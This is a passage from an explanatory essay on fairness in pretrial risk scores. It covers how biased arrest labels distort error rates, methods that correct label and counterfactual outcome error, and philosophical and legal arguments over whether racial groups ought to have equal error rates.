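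Racial differences in arrest rates per offence vary by type of crime. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite limited evidence that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime. The evidence of unequal policing is strongest for drug offences. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Because most arrests are for less serious offences, a score trained on any new arrest is more likely to reflect unequal policing than one trained on arrests for violent crime.

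### How much label error overturns a finding

Fogliato and colleagues worked out how far uncaught offenders could change a fairness finding. They call these people hidden recidivists. Let α be the hidden recidivists' share of all defendants in a group, made up of α₁ with a flag and α₀ without one. The true rates are then

- false positive: (flagged and not rearrested − α₁) / (not rearrested − α)
- false negative: (unflagged and rearrested + α₀) / (rearrested + α)
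- precision: (flagged and rearrested + α₁) / flagged,

where each phrase stands for a share of the whole group. In the simplest version, nobody is wrongly arrested and only white defendants include hidden recidivists. Fogliato and colleagues call these assumptions implausible and use them to keep the formulas short. One can also read α as the extra hidden offending among white defendants compared with Black defendants.

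In ProPublica's data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were arrested again. If the two groups offended at the same rate, α would be 12 percent. The next table applies the formulas to ProPublica's rounded rates.

| Measure | Black, recorded | White, recorded | White, if 40% of hidden recidivists are flagged | White, full possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 19% | 4–29% |
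| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 51% | 37–60% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% | 73% | 59–94% |

In this scenario the groups offend equally, but the gaps in the error rates remain whichever white offenders escaped arrest. Critics of ProPublica sometimes treated those gaps as a by-product of unequal reoffending. Fogliato and colleagues found that for most ways of dividing α, the gaps were larger than the recorded ones. The white false negative rate falls, narrowing that gap, only if the score flags more than 52 percent of hidden recidivists. The white false positive rate rises, narrowing the other gap, only if the score flags fewer than 23 percent of them. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one gap must be as large as recorded or larger.

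Northpointe's defence is much more sensitive to hidden recidivism. It relied on precision being similar in the two groups and slightly higher for Black defendants. If 1.3 percent of white defendants were hidden recidivists with a flag, precision would be equal in the two groups, and if more were, it would be higher for white defendants. By contrast, closing the false positive gap would require about 30 percent of white defendants to be hidden recidivists without a flag. No number of hidden recidivists could close the false negative gap, because only 14 percent of white defendants have a flag and no new arrest.

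These thresholds depend on the assumption that the Black defendants' records are accurate. The formulas also work without that assumption, but the ranges of possible gaps are then wider. The method corrects recorded outcomes, so it does not address the effect of detention. Fawkes and colleagues reproduced the bounds with a general computer search and warned that a sensitivity analysis with unrealistic assumptions can give a false sense of security.

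### Correcting the label and the missing outcome together

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, deal with both problems at once. Let a be the chance that a released person who does not offend is arrested anyway, and b the chance that one who does offend escapes arrest. If μ0\* is the true risk of offending on release, then the rearrest rate among released people is

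μ0 = (1−b) × μ0\* + a × (1−μ0\*), so μ0\* = (μ0 − a) / (1 − a − b).

If 28 percent of released defendants of a given type have a new arrest, a is 5 percent and b is 30 percent, their true risk is 0.23/0.65, or about 35 percent. The method builds this correction into model training and uses inverse probability weights to make released people represent everyone. Like the earlier estimators, it requires consistency, positivity and no unmeasured confounding.

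The two error chances can differ by decision, so correcting the label separately can fail. Guerdan and colleagues show this with an American healthcare programme that used medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Among patients without that need, costs wrongly indicated it for 37 percent of those outside the programme and 64 percent of those in it, probably because patients in the programme received closer attention, which raised their costs. Supervised release could have the same effect if officers notice offences that would otherwise go unrecorded.

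Guerdan and colleagues ran a simulation with 60,000 cases in which they knew who would truly have the bad outcome without treatment. They tried five combinations of a and b.

| Model | Accuracy across the five settings |
|---|---|
| No correction | 47–56% |
| True labels, but past decisions ignored | 60–62% |
| Correction for past decisions only | 51–75% |
| Both corrections, with a and b known | 73–75% |
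| Both corrections, with a and b estimated | 65–69% |
| Trained on the true outcome without treatment | 77% |

Correcting only for past decisions worked best when a and b were equal, since equal errors don't change who is more likely than not to have the outcome. Policing is unlikely to produce equal errors, because missed offences are probably far more common than wrongful arrests.

To estimate a and b, an analyst needs two outside facts, which Guerdan and colleagues call anchors. The arrest rate among people certain not to offend equals a, and the rate among people certain to offend equals 1−b. A known average rate of offending can replace either fact. In tests on data from a health insurance lottery and a job training trial, with artificial label errors, the method did well with the first and third anchors and badly with the second. Nobody in the insurance data was certain to have the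 outcome, and the highest estimated risk was about 85 percent.

The second anchor would be risky in court data too. Suppose the riskiest defendants have an 80 percent chance of offending and police catch 70 percent of offenders, with no wrongful arrests. Then 56 percent of these defendants will be arrested. An analyst who assumes they are all certain to offend will conclude that police catch only 56 percent of offenders, and will overestimate everyone's risk by a quarter.

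Guerdan and colleagues also assume that a and b are the same for everyone who receives the same decision. An audit of racial fairness can't assume this, because it has to correct for unequal arrest rates. Guerdan and colleagues suggest combining their method with existing ones that allow errors to vary by group, which would require anchors for each racial group. Surveys of victims or offenders could supply an average rate of offending, but these surveys also have errors, and the relevant average is for defendants on release, not the general public.

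Webb and Wells (2025), in *COMBO and COMMA*, offer software that estimates label errors without a reliable measure of the true outcome. It infers that outcome from the features that predict it and the features that predict mistakes in recording it. For pretrial cases, their model can treat the algorithm's recommendation and the judge's later decision as two imperfect measurements of whether a defendant would fail on release. This avoids the need for anchors, but it uses the judge's decision as evidence about the defendant's true outcome. If judges are harsher on one group for reasons unrelated to risk, the model has to separate that harshness from real differences in risk, and how well it does this depends on assumptions about which features affect each.

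## Whether equal counterfactual error rates are fair

A court that knew a score's counterfactual error rates exactly for every racial group would still have to decide whether those rates should be equal. Philosophers, lawyers and statisticians disagree about this, and most of their arguments would apply equally if no outcomes were missing.

### The case for equal rates

A court has no good reason to jail a defendant, Black or white, who would not commit an offence if released. If judges follow a score that flags 20 percent of such Black defendants and 11 percent of such white defendants, they will jail the Black defendants at nearly twice the rate of the white defendants.

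Mishler and colleagues connect this complaint to disparate impact. They use "discriminatory disparate impact" as shorthand for any system in which detention depends on race among people with the same Y0. The legal doctrine is narrower because it allows justified disparities. Mishler and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about how to measure fairness, and offer this link as one reason to favour equal error rates.

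In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defended a related measure, the ratio of false positives to false negatives within each group. When a court chooses a cut-off score, it decides how many needless detentions it will accept to avoid one missed offence. If the ratio differs by race, the court may be giving less weight to one group's liberty. ProPublica's COMPAS figures imply about 1.5 false positives per false negative among Black defendants and about 0.75 among white defendants. Hellman treats such a gap as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as unfairness in itself.

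Equalising this ratio can widen other gaps. Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, cites Richard Berk's study of a risk tool for juveniles. When Berk equalised the ratios, the false positive rate fell from 28 to 22 percent for Black juveniles and from 16 to 8 percent for white juveniles, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 14 percentage points.

### One threshold and two risk distributions

A court can apply one threshold to everyone and still have unequal error rates, as the earlier comparison of release decisions at equal risk showed. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) make this their main objection to equalising error rates. They define the outcome as whether a person would commit a crime if released, so the objection applies directly to counterfactual error rates.

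They start with how a court should choose a threshold for detention. If detaining someone does harm c and preventing a crime does good b, detention does more good than harm when the person's risk is above c/b. A court that considers preventing a crime twice as valuable as avoiding a detention should therefore detain people with a risk above 50 percent. Applying this threshold to everyone treats equally risky people alike.

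Suppose two groups of 1,000 defendants have the following risks, and the score estimates them perfectly.

| Risk if released | People in group 1 | People in group 0 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 640 | Release |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | Release |
| 70% | 400 | 270 | Detain |

In group 1, 600 people would not reoffend, and the court detains 120 of them, or 20 percent. In group 0, 720 people would not reoffend, and the court detains 81 of them, or 11 percent. The false negative rates are 30 percent in group 1 and 32.5 percent in group 0. The court applies the same standard to everyone, but group 1 has more people above the threshold and fewer who would not reoffend.

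The court could close the gap in false positive rates by also detaining group 0's 90 people with a 30 percent risk. This would raise group 0's false positive rate to 20 percent, but 63 of the 90 would not have reoffended, and people in group 1 with the same risk would remain free. The gap in false negative rates would also grow, from 2.5 to about 7 percentage points. If each detention does 1 unit of harm and each prevented crime brings 2 units of benefit, the change does 90 units of harm and brings 54 units of benefit.

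Alternatively, the court could release 175 of the group 1 members with a 70 percent risk, which would avoid 175 units of detention but lose about 245 units of crime prevention. Either way, the court does worse by its own values. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that most victims of violent crime know the offender, so much of the harm from releasing dangerous people falls on the community that the adjustment was meant to help.

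They found a similar pattern in Broward County, where 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants had a new violent arrest. If the best threshold were 25 percent, equal false positive rates would require a threshold of 31 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. (The paper's sentence attaches these figures to the opposite groups, which contradicts its own conclusion that white defendants would face too strict a threshold.)

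A court could also equalise the rates by making the score worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel gradually removed information that distinguished low-risk from high-risk Black defendants. The score's ranking accuracy was originally 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The false positive rates became equal only when the accuracy for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, little better than guessing.

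A group's false positive rate can fall without the group being better off. Suppose police begin arresting people in group 1 for minor drug offences, which brings 300 more people before the court, each with a 10 percent risk. The court releases them all. Group 1's false positive rate falls from 20 to 14 percent, even though the court detains the same people as before and police have arrested 300 more.

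A defender of equal rates can reply that a person's risk, in this sense, depends on what information the score uses. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a calibrated score can still discriminate. For example, a bank that predicted default from postcodes alone could refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas, even if people in each postcode defaulted at the same rate whatever their race. A gap in error rates is therefore a good reason to ask whether the score leaves out something that would separate safer people from riskier ones.

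Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that detention may do more harm to Black defendants, which could justify a higher threshold for them. But the size of the increase should depend on how much greater the harm is, and it might not make the error rates equal.

The objection applies equally to recorded outcomes, because the arithmetic is the same for Y and Y0. In an expanded 2023 version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues say their criticism also applies to rules that allow small gaps between groups.

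### Whether anyone has a complaint

The philosopher Robert Long goes further. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves unfair, even when nothing else is at stake. He imagines a teacher marking papers from two discussion sections:

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
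| Bs the teacher gives | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

The teacher uses the same marking scheme for both sections, and 80 percent of the Bs are correct in each. A student in section 2 who deserved an A but got a B complains that section 1 had a much lower error rate. Long replies that the student has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have marked his paper the same way. Long argues that if belonging to the other group would not have helped the student, he has no complaint about how the teacher treated his group.

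In a variation, the teacher marks section 1 more harshly and gives it 12 Bs, three of them undeserved. Section 1's false positive rate is now 15 percent, still far below 40 percent, but the student is better off in section 2.

Long's claim that the student's risk of error is 20 percent in either section is open to question, because 20 percent is the share of Bs that are wrong. Among students who deserve an A, the share who get a B is 10 percent in one section and 40 percent in the other. The argument is stronger if it relies only on the fact that the same paper would receive the same grade in both sections.

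Someone who favours equal error rates can reply that race differs from a discussion section because changing sections leaves the student's paper the same, while a Black defendant with five prior arrests might have had three if he had been white. He may therefore have good reason to wish he had belonged to the other group. But his complaint is about how he acquired his record, which is closer to Kusner's criterion, and equal error rates would not necessarily address it.

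Long also considers a programme that gives money to people at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants have a higher recorded rearrest rate, so equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for them, and fewer of them would receive the money. Equalising the rate at which the programme fails to help people who need it would also tend to take money away from Black defendants, because accurate scores usually miss a smaller share of such people in the higher-risk group. A defender of equal error rates might reply that equality matters only for harmful errors, and that a needless payment harms nobody, but this would not usually avoid the problem.

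Long thinks the demand for equal rates seems so plausible because people confuse prediction with a lottery. Suppose the organisers of a caving trip know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough to go, but they have room for only 120 people. They should give all 150 the same chance of missing out. Organisers who don't know people's heights can only go by the evidence, and their error rates will depend on how height varies in each group. A court that knew who would not reoffend could release them all, so it would not need to give them equal chances of wrongful detention.

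Brian Hedden made a related argument in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), using coins whose chances of landing heads are known exactly. Suppose 20 people in each of two rooms each toss a coin, and a forecaster predicts heads whenever a coin's chance of heads is above 50 percent. In one room, ten coins have an 80 percent chance of heads and ten have a 20 percent chance. In the other, ten have a 60 percent chance and ten have a 40 percent chance. Each room should produce about ten heads, but the forecaster will wrongly predict heads for about 20 percent of the tosses that land tails in the first room and 40 percent in the second.

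Nobody could make a better forecast, and the forecaster ignores which room a person is in. Both rooms have the same base rate, so the gap in error rates comes only from how widely the chances vary. Hedden concludes that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness, although calibration within groups may be.

The coin example shows that unequal error rates can arise without unfairness, but not that they arise this way in court, where police and judges helped to produce the evidence and a group's records may be less informative because of how officers treated its members. Long accepts that error rates can matter indirectly. A community may suffer more damage as a larger share of its harmless members is jailed, and unequal rates can be a symptom of a badly calibrated score.

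Long uses recorded rearrests and deliberately sets aside the fact that detention can change the outcome. His argument works equally well for Y0, because calibration and base rates both have counterfactual versions.

### The dominance theorem

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that, for almost every population, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalised odds is strongly Pareto dominated. This means that every decision maker in some set would prefer the same available alternative. In their example, D=1 means admission to college and the outcome is graduation if admitted, but they note that the result extends to conditions based on Y0.

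The theorem has these main conditions:

- **Agreement within groups.** All the decision makers agree on which people are worth choosing, and they rank the members of any one group in the same order. They may disagree about how strongly to favour one group over another.
- **Continuous variation.** The value of choosing a person varies smoothly across the population, so no large cluster of people has exactly the same value.
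- **A limit on numbers.** The policy can choose no more than a fixed share of people.
- **Candidates in every group.** Each group can include people worth choosing.

The proof relies on the fact that a policy can avoid being dominated only if it applies a threshold within each group. With two groups, requiring equal treatment of people with Y0=1 makes one threshold depend on the other, and the limit on numbers then fixes both. People with Y0=0 will therefore receive equal treatment only by coincidence. A slight change in the population would end the coincidence, which is why the theorem holds for "almost every" population.

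Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrated the result with 100,000 hypothetical college applicants. For each fairness criterion they tested, they found the policy that best balanced graduation and diversity while meeting the criterion. In every case, an unconstrained policy would have produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group.

Kusner's criterion was even more restrictive in this example, because it required the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their test scores. This happens when race affects every other feature unpredictably. If race changed everyone's record by the same amount, as in the earlier example where policing added two arrests, the criterion would allow other policies.

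The theorem has limited force for bail decisions. A judge who would detain people above a 30 percent risk and one who would detain them above 50 percent disagree about someone at 40 percent, so together they do not satisfy the first condition. A single judge satisfies it, but the theorem then shows only that this judge could do better by their own standards without the constraint. Another judge might not prefer the same alternative.

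The assumption that people vary continuously can also fail. The PSA's scaled scores have only six values, so large numbers of defendants look identical to a court that uses only these scores. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that many more policies can avoid being dominated when people cluster in this way.

The theorem also doesn't establish how much better the alternative would be. In a simulation, Mishler and Kennedy's penalised scores removed most of a gap between groups with almost no loss of accuracy, which suggests that the difference can be small.

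A deeper disagreement is about what a policy is for. In the theorem, a policy's value is the sum of the values of its decisions about individuals. That sum can reflect a preference for one group's members, but not the belief that harmless people of different races should face the same chance of detention. To someone who holds that belief, a policy that breaks the condition is worse in a way the sum leaves out. Nilforoshan and colleagues instead recommend that decision makers state which outcomes they want and choose the policy that best achieves them.

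The same theorem applies to observed equalised odds and principal fairness, so it is no reason to prefer recorded outcomes to counterfactual ones.

### Objections peculiar to the counterfactual version

Nobody observes Y0 for detained people, so a man wrongly detained because of a flag cannot prove the mistake or claim compensation for it. If chance affects whether people reoffend, there may be no fact about what he would have done if released.

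This objection applies only to counterfactual error rates, because observed rates concern events that happened. But relying only on what happened means counting a dangerous man as harmless if jail kept him from offending.

A better reply is that the counterfactual false positive rate can be calculated from risks alone, without knowing what each detained person would have done. If a court detains 200 people who each have a 70 percent risk, about 60 of those detentions are needless, although no one can say which. Epidemiologists likewise estimate how many deaths air pollution causes without identifying which people it killed.

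The case for equal rates began with two harmless men whom the court treated differently, but under this reply the formula counts a man with a 70 percent risk as three-tenths of a harmless person. A gap in error rates then depends on how risk is distributed within each group and where the threshold falls, which makes Corbett-Davies and Goel's objection harder to avoid.

Y0 also depends on the conditions of release. A court that measured Y0 when defendants were released without help such as bus fares or reminders could treat as justified many detentions that it could have avoided cheaply.

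### When violent rearrest is rare

Even equal error rates could leave too many harmless people in jail. The problem is greatest for violent crime, which courts have the strongest reason to prevent. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) reports that in most places only 2 to 5 percent of released defendants are rearrested for a violent felony before trial.

Pollanen measures a flag's strength by its likelihood ratio, LR, the share flagged among people who would have such an arrest divided by the share flagged among people who would not. If p is the base rate, then

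precision = 1 / (1 + (1−p)/p × 1/LR).

Suppose 300 of 10,000 defendants would have a violent arrest if released. A score flags 40 percent of them, or 120 people, and 10 percent of the other 9,700, or 970 people. Its likelihood ratio is 4, within the range of 2 to 6 that Pollanen estimates for current tools. Of the 1,090 people flagged, 970, or 89 percent, would have no violent arrest. Even if the error rates were identical for every race, a court that followed the flags would detain about nine people to prevent one violent arrest.

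With a base rate of 3 percent, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. Federal law requires "clear and convincing evidence" that a defendant is dangerous, and federal judges in a 1982 survey put that standard at about 75 percent certainty on average. To reach that level, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of 97. Pollanen offers these legal standards as comparisons and does not claim that courts must apply them to scores. Rescaling a score to make its probabilities accurate doesn't help a flag meet these standards, because it leaves the ranking of defendants unchanged.

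The base rate comes from released people, so it is too low if judges detain the most dangerous defendants. Pollanen describes the analysis as conservative in this respect, but a higher base rate would make the flags more accurate. At a base rate of 6 percent, the same score would have a precision of about 20 percent, so about four in five flagged people would still have no violent arrest. Some of them might commit other crimes or avoid arrest, so this figure may overstate the share who would do no harm. If the outcome were any new arrest and the base rate were 25 percent, precision would be 57 percent.

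Whether a flag with 11 percent precision can justify detention depends on how harmful detention is. By Corbett-Davies and Goel's formula, a court should detain people with an 11 percent risk only if preventing one violent crime is worth about nine detentions. Pollanen cites a cost-benefit analysis by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that put the necessary risk well above 50 percent. If they are right, a court should not detain anyone because of such a flag alone, and equalising the flag's errors by race would not make detention fair.

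Heavy policing can reduce precision further. In another of Pollanen's examples, two groups have the same 3 percent base rate, and a score counts ten risk factors such as past arrests. Among people who would have no violent arrest, each factor appears in 15 percent of one group and 35 percent of the more heavily policed group. The score flags 1.1 percent of these people in the first group and 14.8 percent in the second. Its precision is 64 percent for the first group and 11 percent for the second. Here unequal false positive rates do reveal a serious problem with the score, but checking precision would reveal it too.

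### Prediction and past inequality

Mayson argues that adjusting scores cannot solve the underlying problem, because every prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate prediction of arrest will assign them a higher risk. This is true whether a judge or an algorithm makes the prediction, and whether the outcome predicted is the recorded one or Y0. Modelling Y0 can remove the effect of past detention from the data, but it cannot remove the effects of policing or poverty on who is arrested after release.

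What a court should do depends on why the arrest rates differ. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, Mayson thinks the court should stop predicting arrests and try to predict serious crime instead. Adjusting the error rates would require knowing how much arrests misrepresent offending, which is usually unknown. If the available data don't fairly represent serious crime either, she argues, the court has no basis for predicting it.

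For cases where the groups really do offend at different rates, Mayson objects that equal error rates compare people who will turn out to have the same outcome. A court has to act before it knows the outcome, so it can compare people only by their risk. To equalise the error rates, it might have to flag white defendants at a 15 percent risk and Black defendants only at 25 percent. A person with a 20 percent risk would then be labelled "high risk" if white but not if Black. Mayson calls it incoherent to base a prediction on outcomes that nobody can yet know.

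That criticism is too strong if error rates are used only to evaluate a score. Doctors judge a screening test partly by how often it wrongly flags healthy people, although they don't know who is healthy when they order the test. A court can likewise ask how a rule distributes wrongful detentions without using anyone's future outcome to make a decision. Mayson's argument is stronger against forcing the rates to be equal, because that requires treating people with the same risk differently by race.

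Mayson also warns that equal rates can leave Black communities with more errors. If a score misses half of would-be reoffenders in each group, and 400 people in one group and 280 in another would reoffend, it misses 200 in the first and 140 in the second. People who live near the missed reoffenders suffer much of the harm. She cites an estimate from Broward County that equalising false positive rates without detaining more people would increase violent crime by 7 percent, and that 17 percent of the people detained would be low-risk. She does not claim that equalising rates always increases the burden on Black communities, since the result depends on the base rates and on both kinds of error.

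Mayson would rather change what happens to people whom a score flags than have courts return to unaided judgement, which relies on much of the same history and is harder to inspect. If a flag led to transport, treatment or help with housing instead of jail, a false positive would cost the public some money but would not take away anyone's liberty. A disadvantaged group with a higher rate of flags would then get more help, and the people with the strongest complaint would be those whom the score had missed.
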